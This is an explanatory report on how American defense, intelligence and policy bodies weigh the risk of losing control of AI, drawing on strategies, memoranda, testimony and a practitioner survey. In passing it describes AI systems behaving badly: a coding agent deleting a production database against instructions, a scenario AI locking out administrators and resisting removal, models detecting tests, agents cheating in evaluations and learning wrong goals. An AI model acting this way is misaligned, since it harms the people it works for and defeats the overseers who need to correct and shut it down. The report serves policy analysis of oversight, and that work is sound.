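# Why National Security Institutions Discount the Risk of Losing Control of AI

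## What loss of control means and what it is to discount it

In AI research, loss of control means that people can no longer stop, correct or contain what an AI system does. The worry is as old as the field, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Today it mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because companies and governments increasingly let them act on computers with little supervision. Security institutions (defense ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and the councils that coordinate them) treat these models mainly as something to compete over with rival states and as tools to adopt quickly. Many people who work in these institutions think the risk of losing control gets too little weight in orders, budgets and plans. Others reply that the danger is speculative and that the evidence warrants giving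 it little weight.

Experts have not agreed on a single definition of loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar, the loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, considers control lost when the operator can neither prevent unintended outcomes nor return the system to an earlier safe state. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might detect such events from public sources, quotes that wording alongside a policy practitioner who called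 the concept "poorly defined to date".

Whether institutions appear to neglect loss of control depends partly on how the term is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defends a definition so broad that people have been losing some degree of control to fairly simple software for years, and every agency that tests its software already works on the problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers a narrow definition because catastrophic cases call for a different kind of response. Under that definition, loss of control has never happened. A critic who wants to show neglect and an official who wants to deny it can each choose the definition that supports their case.

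Loss of control is different from misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state causes by deliberately using AI, as when a criminal gang has a model write malicious code. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, since people may still be able to limit what it can access and switch it off. Loss of control also does not require a system that works against its overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts scenarios in which people cede control passively, by handing over one decision after another.

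Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe cases, in which a system undermines oversight: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it can do damage. Developers shape capability and propensity, but the customer largely decides the deployment. A defense ministry that connects a model to its networks chooses what the model may access and what it may do without approval.

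### Three degrees of lost control

The most useful scale for government purposes comes from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no ready-made definition of loss of control in other safety-critical fields. In American defense documents alone, the term can mean an adversary's seizure of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, the theft of information, or a mishap in air combat. They instead drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, kept the 12 that were concrete enough for their economic cost to be estimated, and plotted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

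The exercise produced three bands. One of these, a deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control proper, though they acknowledge that some may be early signs of something worse.

Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Their example is "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow almost to a stop. People eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. An AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing would usually count as bounded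 loss of control too.

Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible. Human extinction is the standard example and the outcome of all four scenarios in this category. The other eight scenarios involve bounded loss of control.

The line between deviation and the other categories comes from a threshold set by American security agencies. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security, with the intelligence agencies and others, worked out how much economic loss turns an incident into a national-level event. The highest figure, for a cyberattack on data, was $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation, and Stix and colleagues adopted it as their lower boundary. The scale is weak for planning because it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so a short disaster and a persistent one that costs as much look the same on the graph. It also doesn't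 estimate likelihood. Still, it moves the discussion away from extinction and toward events of a size for which governments already have emergency plans.

### How a military system could come to pursue the wrong goal

Armed forces have long experience with software that fails. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Engineers can trace that kind of fault through the program's explicit rules. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains why misalignment is a different problem. A neural network acquires its behavior in training instead of having developers write it line by line. That behavior is encoded in as many as trillions of numerical parameters, which nobody can simply read.

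An AI system can acquire the wrong goal through goal misgeneralization, in which the developers specify the right objective but the system learns a different one that happened to coincide with it during training. In the textbook case, researchers trained an agent to run through a game's obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge, because it had learned to go right. Both goals would have earned the same scores throughout training, so the researchers could not have used the scores to distinguish them.

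CNAS suggests a military counterpart, a system that has learned to pursue tactical success without regard for escalation. Developers might reward a planning model, over thousands of simulated battles, for plans that defeat the opposing force. In every simulation the opponent gives up once it has lost the battle, so winning the battle always ends the conflict. The model passes its tests and is then used in a real crisis with a nuclear-armed state, whose leaders would take a strike on their radars as the start of a general attack. The model recommends the strike because it would win the battle, even though the commanders using the model want to end the crisis.

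So far this is only misalignment, because an officer can still reject the plan. It becomes loss of control when the system is allowed to act on its own plan, or when events move too fast for anyone to check the plan. CNAS expects pressure in that direction, because a planning system is more useful once it is connected to the command network.

Making a system more capable does not correct the fault. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets finds them more efficiently as it improves. Ordinary test and evaluation, the independent checking of a system before and during use, may miss the fault because the learned goal and the intended one produce the same behavior until conditions change. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. In certain misalignment evaluations in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent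 of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for the model before it.

CNAS acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from contrived laboratory scenarios, and that up to early 2026 the misbehavior researchers saw in deployed systems was milder than what they provoked in experiments. But it is risky to rely on that difference in war, because war produces situations that no training set contains, and an enemy will be trying to create more of them.

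### Rivals and hazards

A rival threat comes from an adversary with intentions and capabilities, whom a state can spy on, deter, outspend or defeat. A shared hazard has no enemy behind it and can harm every state, including the one that creates it. Misalignment is a shared hazard because it can arise in training without any adversary's involvement. Stix and colleagues add that a strict loss of control could begin in one country and would harm all of them, which gives each government a stake in how carefully the others work on AI.

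The sensible response depends on whether the threat is a rival or a shared hazard. Building faster usually makes a state safer from a rival, but a shared hazard may start in the state's own program, and being ahead of the rival does not protect the state from the rival's accident.

These categories will overlap in real cases. An adversary can plant a hidden trigger in a model, which may then behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools detect both. Rivalry can also make loss of control more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that more frequent and more severe conflict leads to hasty deployment with fewer safeguards, in places least able to notice that something has gone wrong.

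### The institutions

Most of the evidence on how governments weigh these dangers is about the United States, with Britain as the main comparison. The same six bodies come up repeatedly.

- The Pentagon, the Department of Defense (now also styled the Department of War), runs the American armed forces and buys, tests and fields their AI systems.
- The intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies, collects and analyzes information about foreign powers and warns the government of coming dangers.
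- The National Security Council, in the White House, coordinates the departments and brings their advice to the president.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, the Secretary of War works through its director on the secure deployment of frontier models.
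- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models and researches their risks, and has done joint work with CAISI.

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, a phrase some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The office therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most writing about it predates the change and uses CAISI. The center says it will focus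 on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). All three fit misuse better than loss of control, although the center has also published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

### Three senses of discounting

An institution discounts a risk when it gives the risk less weight than the available evidence supports. It can do so in belief, in priority or in action. It discounts in belief when its people think the danger is less likely or less serious than they should. It discounts in priority when they accept that the danger is real but rank it too far below others. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 acknowledges that imperfect alignment carries risks but ranks them lower, rightly or wrongly: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the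 risks of imperfect alignment". An institution discounts in action when it produces too few orders, tests, posts or plans to address the danger, whatever its people believe.

An institution can fail to act even when its staff take the danger seriously. An analyst may be convinced that loss of control is likely but have no office to report to, no budget, and no agreed warning sign that would oblige a superior to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments had no common framework for analyzing such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. A survey such as the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, which had 111 respondents, can therefore show what practitioners believe but not what their agencies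 do. Apparent inaction is also ambiguous, since it may mean that officials think the risk is minor, that they know of no measure worth paying for, or that the work is secret.

Giving a risk little weight is an error only if the evidence supports giving it more. The right weight depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1.4 trillion disaster has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1.4 billion a year, the threshold for a national-level event. But nobody has a defensible estimate of the probability of losing control of AI, and multiplying a large imagined loss by an invented probability can justify any budget.

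The best available grading of the evidence comes from Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026). In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. No study gave strong grounds to expect its results to carry over to real deployments. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the sample probably favored striking positive results, so the modest grade is unlikely to reflect a wish to play down the danger.

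They advise regulators to give the risk proportionate attention, without dismissing it or taking resources from dangers backed by firmer evidence. They also point out that loss of control may always look less well documented than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable. By this reasoning, an agency may reasonably rank the risk below cyberattack, but giving it no weight is a mistake.

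The grading is now dated, however, because it covers systems only up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 to judge that then-current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Both assessments came before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, in the summer of 2026, that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

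If security institutions do give the risk too little weight, there are four main possible reasons. First, states built these agencies to watch and outmatch rivals, so they may overlook a hazard that doesn't come from an enemy. Second, the lack of a precedent may matter more, since people judge dangers by the cases they remember and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the bounded or strict kind. Third, officials may discount the risk to protect their careers, if they expect harsher punishment for letting a rival get ahead than for moving too fast along with everybody else. Fourth, governments may depend so heavily on AI companies that they cannot form their own view. Experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey raised this worry, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the survey found the government unable to verify the leading laboratories' claims.

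The four explanations can all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If missions are the cause, agencies should readily take up AI dangers that involve an adversary. If the cause is a lack of precedent, attention should jump after a serious incident. If blame and career incentives are the cause, what officials recommend on paper should differ from what they think in private. If the cause is dependence on companies, official assessments of the risk should rise and fall with what the companies choose to disclose.

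## What security agencies write and order about AI

Official texts show an institution's priorities more reliably than its staff's beliefs. When a leader signs a strategy or memorandum, subordinates learn which tasks come first, who must do them and by when. If leaders take a danger seriously, they usually make an official responsible for it and set a deadline, rather than just mentioning it. Several American texts from 2026 mention loss of control or something very close to it, but they contain far more orders about adopting AI than about that risk.

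### The January strategy and the Navy's version of it

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy for the whole department. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and says the armed forces must become "AI-first" to win it. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) starts seven flagship projects, each with one accountable leader who must demonstrate progress every month. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff direct access to commercial frontier models.

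Hegseth ranks slowness above "imperfect alignment" as a risk in a sentence under the heading "Speed Wins". He doesn't define alignment, and in an office memorandum the word could mean agreement among departments. The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes it to mean the alignment of AI systems, which is likelier in a text about frontier models. Even on that reading, the sentence shows only that leaders had the trade-off in mind. The orders around it are stronger evidence because people have to carry them out.

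Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", but it is unclear from the wording whether he wants less testing or faster testing. The regular progress measures cover deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. At least in the public text, Hegseth does not ask project leaders to report malfunctions, near misses or cases in which an operator had to override a system.

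Frontier models change within months, so a certification process that takes years approves models that are already outdated. This argument for the strategy is reasonable, but it supports quicker tests. It doesn't settle how much misalignment the department can tolerate in a system that helps to plan strikes, and Hegseth gives no threshold.

The Navy adopted the same trade-off in July 2026. Its new Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence uses the same words and calls for a "wartime footing", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The Navy will measure its performance mainly by how quickly it turns data into a result on the battlefield. Acting Secretary Hung Cao also ordered the creation of an AI War Council by the end of 2026. Before any war begins, the council will authorize wartime changes to the rules for deploying AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung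 Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026).

The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) adds that the service will "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Junior commanders know their own missions best, the usual argument for delegating, but they are poorly placed to notice that the same fault has occurred once in each of fifty units.

### NSPM-11, order by order

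The most authoritative text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, three days after the executive order on AI innovation and security. It outranks a secretary's strategy and binds both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

It is also more careful than the January strategy. Agencies must ensure that every AI technology they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The definitions come close to the language of alignment research and were evidently written with knowledge of the problem of losing control. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

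Sections 3 to 5 of the memorandum contain 18 lettered paragraphs. Paragraph 3(f) only cancels the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, which leaves 17 taskings. The table below sorts these by subject to show how much work each subject gets. Each paragraph counts once, under what officials must produce or do, regardless of the reasons given.

| Subject of the tasking | Paragraphs | Number | With a deadline |
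|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (access to models, computing power, data and skilled staff) | 4(a), 4(b), 4(d), 4(f), 5(a), 5(b), 5(c) | 7 | 5 |
| Rivals (intelligence on foreign AI, protection of American AI from theft) | 4(c), 4(e) | 2 | 1 |
| Vendors (ending contracts with companies that depart from the policy) | 3(b) | 1 | 0 |
| Testing and security (test methods, risk management, baseline security) | 5(e), 5(f) | 2 | 2 |
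| Controllability (autonomous weapons, research on control) | 3(a), 5(d) | 2 | 1 |
| General rules and the classified annex | 3(c), 3(d), 3(e) | 3 | 2 |

Adoption has the most paragraphs under any reasonable sorting. A stricter coder could move paragraph 3(a), on autonomous weapons, to the first row because it uses the phrase "deliberate adoption". Adoption would then outnumber controllability by eight to one. If testing and security are counted as part of control, the ratio is seven to four. The count weights long and short paragraphs equally, so it measures the breadth of attention and does not measure spending.

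The order on controllability research in 5(d) is one of the loosest. Trump tells "agencies" in general to prioritize the research, but he names no lead official, sets no date and requires no report. The hiring order in 5(a) is just as loose. By contrast, the Secretary of War and the heads of the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to change their procurement so they could bring in new models quickly. Both testing paragraphs set the same deadline and name the officials responsible, so the memorandum does order independent checking in firm terms.

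The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or data loss, whether caused by a malfunction or an attack, but none of its public orders uses the term. The definition also wouldn't cover a system that performs very well while pursuing the wrong goal.

The memorandum's strongest clause on control concerns interference by outsiders. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under paragraph 3(b), agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policies. Waivers last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report each one to the White House in writing.

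The clause addresses a real problem, because a commander cannot rely on software that its supplier might withdraw mid-operation. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms in February. But a developer's ability to suspend or alter a model is also one way to correct it when it misbehaves. An agency that takes this ability away needs its own reliable way to shut the model down. The public paragraphs don't require anyone to build one or rehearse using it, although the risk management strategy under 5(e) may address this.

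This pattern fits the idea that agencies readily take up AI dangers when someone hostile or unreliable is behind them. A supplier has intentions, and the government can threaten it with the loss of a contract, but there is no such party behind a goal that a model picked up by accident in training.

But the memorandum also reflects one administration's choice. It replaced the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, whose full title included the words "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The same agencies had the same missions under both memorandums, so those missions alone cannot explain the change.

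Outside critics do not necessarily press for controllable AI either. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organization EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law.

### The intelligence community's testimony

Each year the American intelligence agencies present Congress with an Annual Threat Assessment, their public account of the dangers facing the country. In its 2026 testimony, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) told senators that people must remain in control of how they use AI, and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This describes the machines themselves as the threat and doesn't mention a foreign state behind them. The wording is broad enough to include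 an enemy's autonomous weapons, but it clearly also allows for loss of control.

China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, and the office calls it the most capable competitor. The office adds that adopting AI at scale carries risks whatever happens in that race, and cites recent conflicts in which AI influenced the choice of targets and sped up decisions.

Elsewhere in the testimony, the office gives estimates or examples for the threats it describes. It expects the number of missiles able to reach the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also cites an August 2025 extortion operation that used AI and hit governments, hospitals and emergency services. But it gives no likelihood, date or example for the autonomous machines, and no warning signs for analysts to watch for. The sentence is more advice about what "will be critical"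 than an assessment, and it is of little use to an official deciding what the agencies should collect.

Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 requires the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. That could include an accident in a Chinese laboratory but not one in an American laboratory, even though most of the leading models are American. Other agencies may cover domestic AI, but the order leaves the intelligence agencies, the country's main warning system, focused on foreign threats.

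### A committee for future AI and a directive on weapons

Congress has been more specific about the long-term problem. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to set up a committee of its most senior officials. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, which must formulate policy for AI more advanced than anything that exists, up to and including artificial general intelligence. The statute doesn't define that term, which Lawfare explains as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking.

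Two of the committee's six duties concern what adversaries might do with such systems. Human control comes up under another duty, which is to develop a strategy for adopting advanced AI. As part of that strategy, the committee must assess whether people can override a system by technical or other means. The Pentagon must send Congress the committee's report, including its findings on override, by January 31, 2027, and the Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part.

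The committee seems unlikely to do serious work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its busy members may delegate the drafting to subordinates who leave the hard disagreements for later. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the committee existed, though the Pentagon was not required to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans, and the topics he suggested dealt with competition with China.

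Lawfare reports that in the same act, Congress told the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Unlike the steering committee, which expires at the end of 2027, the center is a standing office with its own basis in law.

Another provision of the act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Under Hegseth's strategy, a new model should be in service 30 days after its release, so the Pentagon could adopt and replace several generations of models before the first formal assessment. Congress counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and is no longer in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have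 very few users.

The Pentagon has had detailed rules for autonomous weapons for years. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. Its stated purposes include minimizing the probability and consequences of failures. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues explain that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon, which can then operate without anyone controlling each shot.

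Under the directive, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

The directive addresses failures in the Pentagon's own machines and names the people accountable for them, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that security institutions can only think about enemies. But it covers weapon systems, so a model that recommends targets or drafts a campaign plan for an officer would probably fall outside it, although a mistake by such a model could do as much damage.

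Trump's memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and argued for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably and might overlook differences between weapons when they deploy them. The deadline seems to have passed without public news of a new version, though the Pentagon may have issued one. An earlier defense act requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, so the defense committees may know more than the public.

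### A warning in a Chinese Party journal

China's official press has been blunter than any of these American texts. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in the November 16 issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), added that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), kept the passage.

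Qing Yuan describes the danger as a shared one that crosses borders quickly and that no country can manage alone. The essay calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

Qing Yuan attributes the failure of states to cooperate to rivalry between them. The essay says that "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, have repeatedly imposed export controls and formed exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations, destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. Qing Yuan therefore proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would delay cooperation on the danger that the essay presents as the most alarming.

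In a July commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may get out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) reports that a growing number of observers consider loss of control a real risk, while giving space to skeptics. Zhong Yan then uses the risk to criticize American policy openly, saying that it leaves AI to the market and neglects safety.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official Chinese statements about risk warning and keeping AI under human control. MIRI, an American institute that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, was looking for encouraging signs.

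None of this shows that Chinese security agencies give loss of control more weight than American ones do. *Qiushi* explains the Party's thinking, and a warning published there does not oblige any commander to test a system or delay its use. The right comparison for NSPM-11 would be the Chinese military's own orders on deploying AI. Qing Yuan notes that armed forces are fielding autonomous weapons faster and that algorithmic errors could escalate a conflict, but does not discuss what China's forces are doing about this.

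### Secret annexes and missing staff lists

The January strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11 as well. The annexes could well include work on controlling AI systems, since a list of a military model's weaknesses would be useful to an enemy. Funding is even harder to judge, because Trump made all of NSPM-11 subject to the availability of appropriations. Only a budget would show how many people the research on controllability under 5(d) employs.

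It has also become harder to see who carries out the orders. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office when the government changed its term for AI. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's redesigned website lists only two leaders and omits basic details of the office's structure and current priorities. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

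The new vocabulary will make it harder to track official attention by counting words. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities, but a search for the term in government documents from 2027 will turn up chatbots and logistics software. Readers could mistake those results for a surge of concern.

The public record probably makes the neglect of control look somewhat worse than it is, because progress on adoption is easier to observe than progress on control. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil had 80,000 daily users when it started in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, and the Pentagon has good reason to publicize such a figure. The White House memorandum allows the new test methods to be classified and calls for publishing them only "where appropriate".

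## What security practitioners say when surveyed

The best evidence of what officials think of the risk is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026. Most of the 111 respondents see a real chance that AI will escape human control within ten years, and many complain that the government has no way to act on a warning. But they follow AI more closely than most of their colleagues do, and the most widely reported result is based on only 56 of them.

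### Who answered

The institute drafted the questions between January and March 2026, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. It sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and earlier participants' suggestions, and collected answers between April 30 and July 15. Participants received $150 for working through more than 70 questions, which 16 of them did in an interview instead of online.

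Eighty-seven percent of the respondents serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47 percent have worked in the Pentagon, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence community. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the Pentagon's share as nearly half of all respondents, but it is about 41 percent of the full sample. Only about 20 respondents have worked in the intelligence community, too few to represent the views of its 18 agencies.

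Most respondents are AI specialists of some kind. Fifty-five percent work mainly in technology or technology policy, and 85 percent deal with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs.

### Lost control and catastrophe

The institute asked for several probabilities. It defined a catastrophe as one in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 million people.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
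| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent; 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe before 2050? | 40 percent of respondents said 5 percent or more; 26 percent said 10 percent or more |
| How likely is human extinction caused by AI within 50 years? | A majority said less than 1 percent |
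| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35 percent said less than 1 percent; 26 percent said 5 percent or more; 24 percent were too uncertain to answer |

The median respondent put the chance of losing control of AI at 33 percent, and so thought people were twice as likely to keep it. Few respondents were close to the median, and the answers clustered at the high and low ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreported the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expect to lose control. At the launch event, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili also overstated the result by saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial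 Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

People who give lost control a one-in-three chance put catastrophe at a few percent, and the two answers are compatible. Suppose a respondent says 33 percent for lost control and 3 percent for catastrophe. Even if every catastrophe they have in mind begins with lost control, at most 3 in 33 cases of lost control, or about 9 percent, would kill over 10 million people. The true share would be lower, because the 3 percent also covers catastrophes from misuse, such as a pandemic started with AI's help, and the catastrophe question runs to 2050. This respondent expects most losses of control to be survivable, like the bounded cases on Apollo Research's scale.

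How alarming the median of 33 percent is also depends on the wording of the question. The full report describes AI operating "outside human control", which could include a brief incident, while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". If respondents saw the longer version, the median is much more alarming. Even a permanent loss of control need not be deadly, though, since a program that keeps copying itself across the internet might be impossible to remove but kill no one.

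The question format may also have widened the gap. Respondents could enter any percentage for lost control, but for catastrophe they chose from a list that included very low ranges, which makes a small answer easier to give. None of these probabilities should be taken as precise. Seventeen respondents contradicted themselves when they forecast AI progress, for example by naming a later year for a 10 percent chance of an event than for a 50 percent chance. The institute kept their central forecasts and dropped their other forecasts.

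### The 61 percent

The headline result is that 34 of 56 respondents, or 61 percent, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept themselves. Only these 56 people gave concrete answers about both the risk and their limit. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 chose the same range for both, and 22 put the risk lower. The 34 people make up 31 percent of the full sample.

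The nine respondents who chose the same range for both questions are hard to classify. Someone who chose "one to five percent" twice might think the risk is 2 percent and accept up to 4. Only 45 percent of all respondents clearly put the risk above their own limit, so the institute is wrong to write elsewhere in the report that "most" do. The sample of 56 is also too small to establish a majority. Even if it were random, the margin of error on the 61 percent figure would be about 13 points either way.

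A respondent whose risk estimate exceeds their limit is not necessarily calling for the United States to slow down. The limit is the risk they would accept in return for AI leadership, while the estimate covers catastrophes from any AI, including a Chinese system or one used by terrorists. They may find the total risk intolerable and still believe that American restraint would barely reduce it.

The question about the pace of development is a better guide to what respondents want. The largest group, 38 percent, chose a balance between speed and safety. Another 32 percent put safety first to some degree, and 29 percent put speed first. That three-point difference is only three or four people, though retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, call the result a tilt toward caution in the foreword. It is more telling that only 2 percent strongly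 prioritized speed. Hegseth's "Speed Wins" probably has only minority support in this group, although the institute did not ask about it.

Only 2 percent of respondents saw no significant opportunity in military AI, and many blamed slow procurement and a fear of failure for holding it back. But they were wary of highly autonomous general-purpose models, which the leading companies are racing to build. Only 10 percent chose these models when asked which type of AI development should come first.

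### Enemies first, until the question changes

When respondents ranked the top threats from AI to American security, 72 percent put adversarial misuse in their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third, at 39 percent each. Ceding agency was the closest of the leading answers to loss of control. The two most common answers both involve hostile actors, as one would expect from people whose job is to watch rivals.

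A simpler reason to put misuse first is that it may come sooner. Of the 25 respondents who answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, 33 percent said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. This surprised Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whom Mauro quotes as saying that people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience agree much less about the danger. The sample is small, but it hints that security professionals may be quicker than technical specialists to accept an AI danger when it involves an enemy.

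The order changed when the institute asked about AI in the armed forces. Respondents were most concerned that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can control, and 62 percent put this in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorization ranked second on average, and the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI ranked third.

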